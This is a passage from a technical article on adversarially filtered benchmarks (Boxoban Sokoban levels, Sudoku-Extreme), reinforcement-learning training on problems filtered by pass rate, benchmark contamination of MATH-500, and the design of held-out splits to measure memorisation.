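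An unsolvable level is Sokoban's equivalent of a wrong answer key, and it would remain in the set after any number of attempts. Guez and colleagues report that a tree search guided by a trained DRC(1,1) solved 94% of the hard set in ten hours, so at most about 200 of its levels could be unsolvable.

### One network, three scores

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) on the 900,000 unfiltered training levels to study how it plans. The network solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, 76.6% of the medium validation levels and 42.8% of the hard levels.

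The network had not trained on any levels in these three sets, so memorisation does not explain the differences. The filter alone lowered its score by 22.7 points on medium levels and by 56.5 points on hard ones. The network solves nearly every level the generator normally produces, but someone who saw only its 42.8% score on hard levels might conclude that it plays Sokoban badly.

The scores also give a second estimate of the keep rate. The network failed 0.7% of unfiltered levels and 23.4% of medium levels. Medium levels can therefore make up at most 0.7/23.4, or about 3%, of the generator's output, since a larger share would have caused more failures than the network had. The estimate is rough because it depends on only seven failures in 1,000 levels, but it is consistent with the 5% limit.

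The agent used to filter the levels had failed every hard level ten times. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained had the same design but different training, and it solved 42.8% of them. Much of the difficulty was evidently specific to the filtering agent, though the newer network may also have trained for longer.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a second kind of network as well, a ResNet, which has no memory between moves. It solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, 59.4% of medium levels and 26.2% of hard levels, so it ranked below the DRC on all three sets. They saved both networks at several stages of training and plotted success on the harder sets against success on unfiltered levels. They concluded that the two designs follow almost the same curve, so networks that are equally good on the easy set are also equally good on the harder ones. Their scores at four of these stages are:

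| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 39.7% | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 59.4% | 99.3% | 76.6% |

These eight versions rank in the same order by success on unfiltered levels as by success on medium levels, apart from two ties. Filtered and unfiltered sets can therefore rank networks the same way while giving very different scores. Phang and colleagues found that rankings agreed much less when strong adversaries filtered MultiNLI. But their 18 language models often had similar scores, while these eight versions differ widely in skill and so are easier to rank.

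The two networks follow the same curve only approximately. When both solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, the DRC solved 66.6% of medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%. When both solved 95.4%, the ResNet was ahead by about 2 points on medium levels. Noise could explain a good part of these differences. Each unfiltered score comes from about 1,000 levels and has a standard error of about half a point, and in this range one extra point on unfiltered levels corresponds to roughly four to seven extra points on medium levels.

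Taufeeque and colleagues mention DRC(1,1) as a possible slight exception to the curve. The adversary for the medium set had the same design, so the exception may reflect the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for models related to the adversary. But DRC(1,1) is hard to compare with the others because it was also much worse overall.

The medium set measures progress late in training better than the unfiltered set does. Between 1 billion and 2 billion training steps, the DRC's unfiltered score rose by 0.1 points, or one level in 1,000, while its medium score rose by more than 6 points.

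The curve describes networks trained on unfiltered levels, and training on filtered levels would probably change it. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on the medium training levels, and it solved 91.5% of the held-out medium levels after 1 billion steps. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network on unfiltered levels, and it solved 70.4% of them after about the same number of steps. The two teams' methods also differed in other ways, such as the penalty for each move, so the choice of training levels may not explain the whole 21-point gap. A larger DRC trained on medium levels solved 94% of the held-out medium levels and 80% of the hard set. The curve is not a sound basis for inferring these networks' unfiltered scores, because a network can improve on the levels it trains on without improving equally on the rest.

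### Memorising Sokoban levels

Guez and colleagues also measured how much their networks depended on familiar levels. They trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 unfiltered levels, repeating the smaller sets many times, and tested them all on the same unfiltered held-out levels.

With 10,000 training levels, the generalisation gap was 6.5 points for the larger network and 33.5 points for the smaller one. The larger network does about three times as much computation, with a much smaller increase in parameters, so it may be better at working out a solution without being much better at memorising one. On levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training, the larger network lost 3.5 points and the smaller one lost 18.5.

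With only 1,000 training levels, the networks solved a smaller share even of the levels they had trained on. Training repeatedly on a small set usually produces a high training score, but a reinforcement learner must find a solution before it can memorise it. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set helps because its levels progress naturally from easy to hard, and that a network given few levels can get stuck. When they trained the same networks to copy an expert's moves instead, the larger network again generalised better, although both had similar training errors on small datasets.

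This experiment used only unfiltered training levels, so it did not measure how large the gap would be on filtered ones. The filter removes the easy levels on which a new agent would have its first successes, so an agent that started with the 3,332 hard levels might learn very little and get a low training score. An agent that had already trained on unfiltered levels would solve perhaps 40% of the hard ones at the start. It could then reach a high training score by finding solutions to more of them through trial and error and remembering those solutions, without improving on other hard levels.

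### A held-out part for the hard set

A 2026 redistribution, *Boxoban Sokoban levels*, keeps the hard set's levels unchanged but divides them into 2,000 "seen" levels for training and 1,332 held-out levels. Both parts passed the same filter, so the difference between an agent's scores on them is a true generalisation gap.

The division follows the order of the original files and is not random. This should matter little if the original team saved the levels in the order the adversary failed them, since later levels would then be no harder on average than earlier ones. Hidden duplicates are also probably rare. Guez and colleagues found only 119 levels that appeared in both the 900,000 unfiltered and the 450,000 medium training levels. Their simple check for repeats might have missed rotated or mirrored copies, but these should be rare too.

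The held-out levels are useful only for testing agents that have never trained on them. All 3,332 levels have been public since 2018 in a single set, so a developer who starts from someone else's agent needs to know which levels it trained on. The held-out part has 1,332 levels, so chance can move a score near 50% by almost 3 points in either direction.

### Sudoku-Extreme

The Boxoban sets used a trained agent to identify hard levels. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a collection built from existing hard puzzles, and measured their difficulty with a conventional solver program. A Sudoku is a 9-by-9 grid in which every row, column and 3-by-3 block must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Each puzzle in the collection has exactly one solution.

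Sudoku-Extreme combines 3,104,157 puzzles from collections known for their difficulty with 1,149,158 easy ones. Strictly speaking, this is not adversarial filtering, because the builders did not simply keep the puzzles that a solver failed. They rated difficulty with tdoku, a program that uses logic where it can and otherwise guesses, backtracking when a guess is wrong. On Sudoku-Extreme, tdoku backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times on Sudoku-Bench, a recent set of handmade puzzles.

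About 27% of the full collection therefore consists of easy puzzles. If the test set has the same mix, a model could score 55% by solving all the easy puzzles and only 38% of the difficult ones.

The builders put 90% of the puzzles in a training set and 10% in a test set. A Sudoku is easy to disguise, for example by swapping every 3 with every 7, so they made sure no test puzzle was a disguised version of a training puzzle. The main version of the benchmark allows only 1,000 training puzzles, usually with 1,000 disguised copies of each, and has 422,786 test puzzles.

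The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small neural network that works on a puzzle by repeatedly updating its internal state, scored 55.0% on the test puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which scored 87.4% with 5 million parameters instead of 27 million. The test puzzles were held out and mostly difficult, and the safeguard against disguised copies makes these scores good evidence that the models learned more than their 1,000 training puzzles.

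Jolicoeur-Martineau found that TRM did worse with more layers and attributes the drop to overfitting, or fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. A four-layer version with fewer repetitions scored 79.5%. In the Sokoban result, by contrast, the larger network had the smaller gap. The better network repeated its computation more often in both cases, so repetition may matter more than size.

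### Training scores on Sudoku

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, provide what most studies of hard benchmarks leave out, which is training and held-out scores side by side. They built a simpler version of TRM called STRM. Some parts of its internal state change quickly and others slowly, because each part averages the network's outputs over a different length of time. The model reads its answer only from the slow parts. The team then removed or changed these features to find out which ones mattered:

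| Version of STRM | Training score | Held-out score | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 95.6% | 91.2% | 4.4 points |
| Answer read from all parts of the state | 97.1% | 86.9% | 10.2 points |
| Every part averages over the same time | 96.1% | 81.9% | 14.2 points |
| No averaging | 99.3% | 55.0% | 44.3 points |

The version with the highest training score has by far the lowest held-out score. Training scores differ by less than 4 points across the table, and held-out scores differ by 36.

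TRM showed the same problem within individual training runs. Glass and colleagues trained it twice, and its score on held-out puzzles peaked at an average of 88.3% and fell to 77.3% by the end, while its training score kept rising. The 88.3% is slightly inflated because the team used some of the test puzzles to choose the best stage. Two competing models fitted the training puzzles almost perfectly but finished with average held-out scores of 14.7% and 19.3%.

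Those two models scored much higher in their original papers, at 96.6% and 97.5%, but they had trained on many more distinct puzzles. The first used 5,000, and the second used the full training set of about 3.8 million, along with extra computation during testing. Glass and colleagues also list 99.90% for *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026), which uses the full collection. A model's failure on the small version may therefore reflect a lack of training data rather than an inability to learn hard Sudoku.

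A training set of 1,000 puzzles had opposite effects on the training score in Sudoku and Sokoban. The Sudoku models receive the full solution to every training puzzle, so they can memorise answers to puzzles they could never have solved themselves, whereas the Sokoban agents receive only rewards and must find each solution before they can remember it. A near-perfect training score on hard examples is therefore weaker evidence of skill when the training data includes the solutions.

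The gaps in the table are approximate because Glass and colleagues measured the two scores under different conditions. Every test puzzle got 16 rounds of computation, while the training scores come from batches in which the model had only just started on some puzzles. With no further training, more rounds raised the complete model's held-out score from 85.1% with 8 rounds to 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. The last figure is higher than the reported training score of 95.6%, so using it would make the gap negative. A precise measurement would use the same number of rounds for both sets, but the 44-point gap is far too large for the difference in conditions to change the conclusion.

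### Hard puzzles solved, easy ones failed

A model that solves hard puzzles usually does better on easy ones, as the Sokoban networks did. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found an exception in an HRM trained on Sudoku-Extreme. They gave it solved Sudoku grids with a single row or a single cell emptied. The model sometimes failed even when only one cell was empty. In other cases it found the answer early and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept the right answer on these nearly solved puzzles only about 75% of the time.

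Ren and Liu attribute this to the training data. HRM was trained to go from a difficult puzzle to its solution and saw few nearly finished grids, so it never properly learned to stop once a puzzle was solved. They added one easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the missing digits filled in. The failures on very easy puzzles disappeared, and the score on the usual test set rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. The easier examples taught HRM something it needed for harder ones, much as WinoGrande's discarded questions helped RoBERTa with the filtered ones.

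These failures show that a model can score lower on easy examples than on hard ones. They do not show that HRM would do badly on newspaper puzzles, because a grid with one empty cell is much easier than anything in an ordinary Sudoku collection. A more direct check is to train on Sudoku-Extreme and test on ordinary puzzles, as *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) does with a collection from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Sudoku-Extreme also includes puzzles from Kaggle, so researchers should first remove any that appear in both sets.

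### Comparing agents with search algorithms

A search algorithm is in some ways better than a trained agent for rating difficulty. A program such as tdoku can solve every puzzle it rates, which rules out impossible puzzles and wrong solutions. Other researchers can run the same program and get the same ratings, whereas repeating the Boxoban filter would require the original trained networks. The program also shares no training or design with the neural networks being tested, so no network scores lower because it resembles the filter.

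Ratings also give more information than a record of which levels an agent failed, enough to draw the kind of difficulty curve that Mehrbakhsh and colleagues used. Boxoban only labels its levels as unfiltered, medium or hard.

But difficulty depends on the search algorithm, just as it depends on the agent. *Nerd Sniped*, an account of Sudoku solvers by the creator of one called tdoku, compares several programs on about 49,000 puzzles with only 17 given digits, the fewest that allow a unique solution. A basic solver averaged 22 million guesses per puzzle, while three stronger solvers averaged between one and two guesses. A filter would therefore keep these puzzles as extremely hard if it used the basic solver, but discard nearly all of them if it used a strong one.

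The bigger drawback is that a neural network may find different puzzles difficult than a solver does. Taufeeque and colleagues let their Sokoban network process a level for a few steps before its first move, and six extra steps raised its success on medium levels by 4.7 points. The number of extra steps a level required was only weakly related to how much work A\*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. The length of the shortest possible solution was a better predictor. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) reports that the levels the network solved only with extra steps tended to need longer solutions. HRM's trouble with nearly complete Sudoku grids is an extreme case of the same mismatch, since any solver fills in one empty cell immediately.

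An agent filter avoids this mismatch by selecting levels that a neural network fails, so it is better for finding the weaknesses of current networks. But the 42.8% on the hard Sokoban levels suggests that some of these weaknesses are specific to the adversary.

Answers can also reflect arbitrary choices made by the search algorithm that produced them. Maze-Hard, which appeared alongside Sudoku-Extreme, keeps only 30-by-30 mazes whose shortest path is longer than 110 steps. A maze can have several equally short paths, but only the path chosen by the search program counts as the official answer. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's training code had rotated and mirrored mazes together with their answers, which produced paths that the program would not have chosen. Training on these copies reduced TRM's test score from 84.6% to 11.7%. When Glass and colleagues recomputed the answers with the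 program's rule for choosing between equal paths, TRM reached 94.5% at its best. To do well on this test, a model has to learn that rule as well as how to find a shortest path.

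## Training rewards of language models on problems filtered by pass rate

Many language models now train on mathematics and programming problems, learning from rewards without worked answers, as the Sokoban agents did. Developers often discard some problems based on the model's pass rate. The training reward then comes from the remaining problems, and this set may change as the model improves.

### Learning from checkable answers

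This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check each final answer against a key (or run the code). Most of the studies below use a version called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage" that compares its reward $r_i$ with those of the others:

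$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the computing power used for the attempts is wasted because the model learns nothing from them.

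### DAPO's dynamic sampling

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, describe a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that replaces such problems as it goes. They call this dynamic sampling. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems from a pool of about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers.
2. Let the current model attempt each problem 16 times, and check the answers.
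3. Discard every problem whose attempts were all correct or all wrong, and put the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 problems, draw more and repeat.
5. Once it is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

The adversary is the model being trained, and the filter removes from training the problems that the model always or never solves. A removed problem stays in the pool, so it can return later when the model is better at it.

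The team added its improvements to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American school competition, from 42% to 50%, the equivalent of two or three more problems. The model also needed fewer updates, which made up for the extra attempts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling improved the quantity that training optimises, but not accuracy on the task.

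*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. With 16 attempts per problem, dynamic sampling keeps a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails. For a problem with pass rate p, the probability of this is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is almost 100% for a pass rate of 50%, but only 15% for a pass rate of 1% or 99%.

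### Rewards that stay level while the model improves

Consider an invented pool of 1,000 problems at three points in training:

| | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved | Pass rate on the whole pool | Average reward after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 300, half the time | 600 | 25% | 50% |
| Middle | 600 | 300, half the time | 100 | 75% | 50% |
| Late | 850 | 100, a quarter of the time | 50 | 87.5% | about 25% |

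Between the start and middle of training, the model's pass rate on the pool triples, while its average reward on the problems left after filtering stays the same. By the late stage, the reward has halved, even though the model has continued to improve. The filter keeps only problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, so the average excludes the problems it has learned to solve every time.

The filter also distorts the rewards of the problems it keeps. If the model solves a problem 99% of the time, the filter keeps only groups with at least one failure, and the average reward in those groups is 93%. A developer can avoid both effects by recording the reward before filtering. The result is still a training score, but it covers the whole pool.

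Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, observed the levelling effect in a training run. Their filter kept a problem only if the current model solved it in 20% to 80% of 16 attempts. The model in training failed about half its attempts throughout. They also saved the filtered batches and tested them on the model from before reinforcement learning and on the finished model, and both scored lower on the later batches than on the earlier ones. The reward stayed near the middle because the problems were getting harder at about the rate the model was improving.

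On 1,024 held-out problems, models trained with the filter surpassed the best result of unfiltered training in fewer steps. With the narrowest filter, which kept problems with pass rates of 40–60%, they needed less than half as many steps. Filling each batch with this filter took many more attempts, however, which could make training take longer overall.

Online filtering, which rechecks difficulty during training, also did better than a filter fixed beforehand. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba averaged 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks after unfiltered training. It averaged 26.3% to 28.4% with fixed filters, and 27.3% to 30.1% with online filters that removed both easy and hard problems. Some of these differences may be noise. Removing only the problems the model never solved lowered the average to 24.9%, even though the model learns nothing about correct answers from them.

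Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer pass rates near one half. They measure how much the model can learn from a problem by the distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the starting model and the best model that training could reach. Training penalises departures from the starting model with strength β, and for a problem with pass rate p the distance is

$$\log\left(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\right)-\frac{p}{\beta}.$$

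Bae and colleagues state that this distance is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = ½, but this bound does not always hold. At p = ½ and β = 1, the distance is 0.120, which is below the bound of 0.125. The bound is a good approximation when β is large, but at β = 0.1 the distance is largest at a pass rate of about 10%. The experiments are therefore better evidence for using problems with middling pass rates than this argument is.

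### Rewards that rise on a fixed set

If a developer filters problems only once, before training, the reward can rise a good deal without much improvement on new problems. Part of that rise is regression to the mean if the developer uses the filtering run as the baseline.

Repeating problems has a more lasting effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They did not filter the problems beforehand, so the result isolates the effect of repetition. For the first five passes, accuracy rose on both the training problems and MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from the same collection. Over the next 15, training accuracy rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at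 about 72%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems the model solved at least seven times in eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

Over the last 15 passes, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt at two harder benchmarks hardly changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model had become more consistent on problems it could already solve, but no longer solved some that it used to solve occasionally.

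Held-out performance can fall as training continues. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose programs a computer can prove correct. Its held-out reward peaked at 0.581 after about 11 passes through the data, when its training reward was 0.595. After that, the model kept improving on the training problems but got worse on the held-out ones.

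Training and held-out results can also improve together. In *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a model for industrial programming, the average training reward rose from 0.295 to 0.446 while the held-out pass rate rose from 45.8% to 54.3%. These gains came in roughly one pass through the data, so the model had little chance to memorise individual problems. The three models and their tasks differ, but the pattern fits the idea that a rising training reward is the best evidence of generalisation before problems start to repeat.

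### Comparing training runs by their rewards

Developers also use training rewards to choose between methods. Yu and colleagues warn against this because, in their experience, the final training reward "often exhibits little correlation" with validation accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. But if their reward figures leave out the problems that the filter discards, the filter could weaken the correlation even without overfitting.

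Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, measured the correlation. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different selections of problems, mostly from DAPO's pool. Several selections used a score for how strongly a problem activates 46 attention heads, components of the network that seem important for reasoning. These are the averages over repeated runs:

| Training problems | Final training reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Minerva Math (university science) |
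|---|---|---|---|
| 1,389 olympiad problems from another pool | 0.775 | 85.4% | 21.2% |
| Middle tenth by activation | 0.485 | 83.5% | 20.9% |
| Random tenth | 0.470 | 83.8% | 19.6% |
| Highest tenth by activation | 0.362 | 84.3% | 20.8% |
| Highest tenth by activation of random heads | 0.296 | 85.7% | 20.5% |
| Lowest tenth by activation | 0.265 | 85.8% | 22.5% |
| All 17,000 problems | 0.200 | 83.7% | 17.5% |

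The selection with the second-lowest reward gave the best results on both tests. Across individual runs, the correlation between training reward and held-out accuracy was −0.18, and across the seven averages it was +0.03.

This is good evidence against ranking methods by training reward when each method uses different problems. A run on easy problems gets more reward whatever the model learns. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) makes the same point about training methods that give the model hints, and compares those methods on problems without hints. The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence that training reward is uninformative in general. The average scores on GSM8K span little more than 2 points, which left little difference for the reward to predict, and the experiment does not test whether reward tracks progress within a single run.

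### Training on one problem

In the most extreme case, the training set is a single problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. They then trained the original model on one highly ranked problem at a time. Each training step used 1,024 attempts, eight at each of 128 copies of the problem.

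Training on a single geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%.

Training accuracy did not reliably track test accuracy in these runs. With a single training problem, training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising. The six-benchmark average rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem, and 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with an algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. In the 1,209-problem run, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, although test results had stopped improving at about step 1,000.

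The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, its answers to the sail problem became a jumble of languages with the correct working mixed in. It still wrote normal solutions to test problems and scored 74% on MATH-500.

The sail problem also has a slightly wrong answer key. The key gives 12.8, but the answer is 12.7 to one decimal place. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so a perfect training score required it to abandon the better answer. Wang and colleagues tried other keys, and also removed the reward for answers altogether:

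| Training signal for the sail problem | Best score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| Key 12.8, as in the dataset | 74.8% |
| Key 12.7, the accurate answer | 73.4% |
| Key 4, a mistake the model sometimes makes | 57.0% |
| Key 929725, an answer it never gives | 64.4% |
| No key, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

With 4 as the key, training accuracy still approached its maximum, but the model scored lower on MATH-500 than with no key. Nearly perfect training scores occurred alongside MATH-500 scores of both 57.0% and 74.8%.

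The table also shows that much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Training with the dataset's key raised the model's score by 38.8 points, and training with no information about correct answers raised it by 27.4. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gains, whether from one problem or the full set, to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. Training on the sail problem improved Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 5 points on MATH-500.

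The bonus for varied output may also explain why the model kept improving after it had mastered its one training problem. Once nearly every attempt is correct, most groups of attempts have no advantages to learn from, and DAPO's filter would discard them. Without the bonus, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

### Reasoning or memorisation?

In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, this raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from another developer, improved little or got worse.

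Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations for why even noisy training helped Qwen. MATH-500 might have been in Qwen's original training data, so that any further training helped it retrieve the answers, or Qwen might be so good at mathematics that it could benefit from noisy training.

To look for contamination, the researchers gave models the first part of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue the text. Given the first 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a version of LiveMathBench released after both models, each reproduced 0.0% of the problems. One would expect this pattern if Qwen had trained on MATH-500.

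The team then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. It produced 20 sets of 1,000 problems, from one calculation step to 20. For the training experiments they used the 5-step and 10-step sets, with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation in each. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been positive. They used a graded reward instead. For the model's answer $a$, the true answer $b$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$,

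$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right).$$

With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded on the 10-step problems. Rewards for wrong answers made its performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

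They also suggest how random rewards could retrieve a memorised answer. GRPO limits how far an update can change the probability of each word, commonly to 20% in either direction. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit applies. Random changes then tend to push the probability up, making the model even more likely to write what it was already likely to write. A word with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, so their effects roughly cancel out.

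### Replies to Wu and colleagues

The recall test is convincing evidence of contamination. The training experiment is weaker evidence about what caused the gains, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It consists of pure arithmetic, uses a graded reward, and asks for long decimals that the model is seldom sure of. The mechanism Wu and colleagues propose would strengthen any answer the model already favours, whether it remembers the answer or can work it out.

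Two replies take up this possibility. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the deciding factor is how good a model already is at a task, and cites two groups of reasoning problems on which Qwen and Llama do well without signs of contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that stronger models are more likely to gain from random rewards. The models it studies include a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions. According to *Checking the Checkers*, *Exploration vs Exploitation* also finds that the probability limits have too small an effect to explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings.

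Anand (2026) checked the recall test in *How Much Is Left Matters* on seven models, using 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026 that most of the models could not have seen. When the models were shown 40% or 60% of a problem, none reproduced the rest exactly, which supports the 54.6% figure. When they were shown 80%, they reproduced the rest in 8.6% of cases, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left.

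The test can also miss contamination. One of Anand's models, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on another model's solutions, reproduced the rest of only 2.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. The later training may have removed the exact wording while leaving some of the benefit of having seen the problems, so a low reproduction rate is weak evidence that a model never saw them.

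Contamination complicates some of the earlier comparisons, because the 20-pass experiment and the one-problem study both used MATH-500 as the held-out test for Qwen2.5-Math models. But it cannot easily explain all of the models' improvement. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 1,209 problems, its score on Minerva Math rose from 11.0% to 33.8%. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model could complete only 0.37% of that benchmark's problems when given the first 60% of each. Better formatting may account for part of the rise, but recall of the problems probably accounts for very little.

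## Held-out tests designed to detect memorisation

Researchers used MATH-500 as a held-out test for Qwen, although Qwen had probably trained on it. A test for memorisation needs examples that the model has not seen but that are otherwise like the ones it trained on. It is hard to meet both requirements, because the examples that best match the training data are often the most likely to have leaked into it.

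### A random split of the filtered set

The simplest design withholds a random part of the filtered set before training. Seen and held-out examples then come from the same process, so the difference between their scores is the generalisation gap, which on average equals Feldman's memorisation value. One part may still be slightly harder by chance, or systematically harder if the split is not random, as with the hard Boxoban levels.

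A developer can correct for this by scoring both parts before training as well as after:

memorisation ≈ (seen after − held-out after) − (seen before − held-out before).

A hypothetical agent trained on unfiltered Sokoban levels solves 41% of the 2,000 hard levels it will later train on and 44% of the 1,332 held-out ones. After that training, it solves 68% and 52%. The gap is now 16 points, but the held-out levels were 3 points easier for this agent before training, so the estimate is 16 − (−3) = 19 points. Equivalently, the agent improved by 27 points on the levels it trained on and by 8 on the held-out ones. The 8 points are a general improvement on filtered levels, and the other 19 come from having trained on those particular levels.

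The "before" scores have to come from a fresh run, not from the filtering run.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied the same formula to the Pythia language models, using copies saved during training. The formula, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two parts would have improved by the same amount without training on the seen examples, and that the seen examples had no effect on the "before" scores. The plain gap needs the stronger assumption that both parts come from the same distribution. Lesci and colleagues note that this assumption can fail, for example when developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data.

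The second assumption fails if the model trained on the examples earlier. If it had already memorised both parts equally well, neither the plain gap nor the formula would reveal this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how extensive such contamination can be. It gave four public base models (models not yet trained further as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test sets, with their answers, reproducing 96.3% of HumanEval (programming problems) and 85.4% of OpenBookQA (science questions). Splitting either test set in half would reveal almost nothing about this model's memorisation, since it has apparently memorised most of both halves.

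*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment sets the second term of Feldman's formula to zero, which assumes that the model could not have solved any of those questions without having seen them. It therefore overcorrects for the reproduced questions and misses leaked questions that the model did not reproduce. None of the four models reproduced a complete HellaSwag question, but the matching rule was strict, so they could still have trained on some.

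### How many examples a split needs

Suppose an agent scores near 50% on both parts and attempts each level once. With 2,000 seen and 1,332 held-out levels, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{2000}+\frac{0.25}{1332}} \approx 0.0177,$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 3.5 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of 2 points, but not one of 16.

Detecting smaller gaps requires far more examples. With two equal parts, a margin of error of 5 points takes about 770 examples in each, and a margin of 2 points about 4,800. A 500-question benchmark split in half has a margin of nearly 9 points, so the comparison could miss a fair amount of memorisation.

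The before-and-after formula combines four scores instead of two, so the margin of error would grow from 3.5 to 4.9 points if an agent's results on a level before and after training were unrelated. They are usually related, because a level that is hard before training tends to stay hard. If all four scores are similar, subtracting the "before" scores makes the estimate more precise when the correlation between a level's two results is above 0.5. Below that, a developer with a truly random split gets a more precise estimate from the plain gap. Giving the agent several attempts at each level raises this correlation by reducing the noise from lucky attempts.

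None of these margins covers variation between training runs. An agent trained again from a different random start might memorise more or less.

A check for memorisation should also use the same version of the model as the published score, because memorisation can appear late in training. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with a setting that increases memorisation. At the end of training, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) on unseen examples was about 2.56 at every setting, while its loss on seen examples ranged from 2.41 at the lowest setting to 1.74 at the highest. But for roughly the first 40% of training, there was almost no difference in loss between seen and unseen examples, so a developer who checked only an early version would have found no memorisation.

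### Copies and unequal filters

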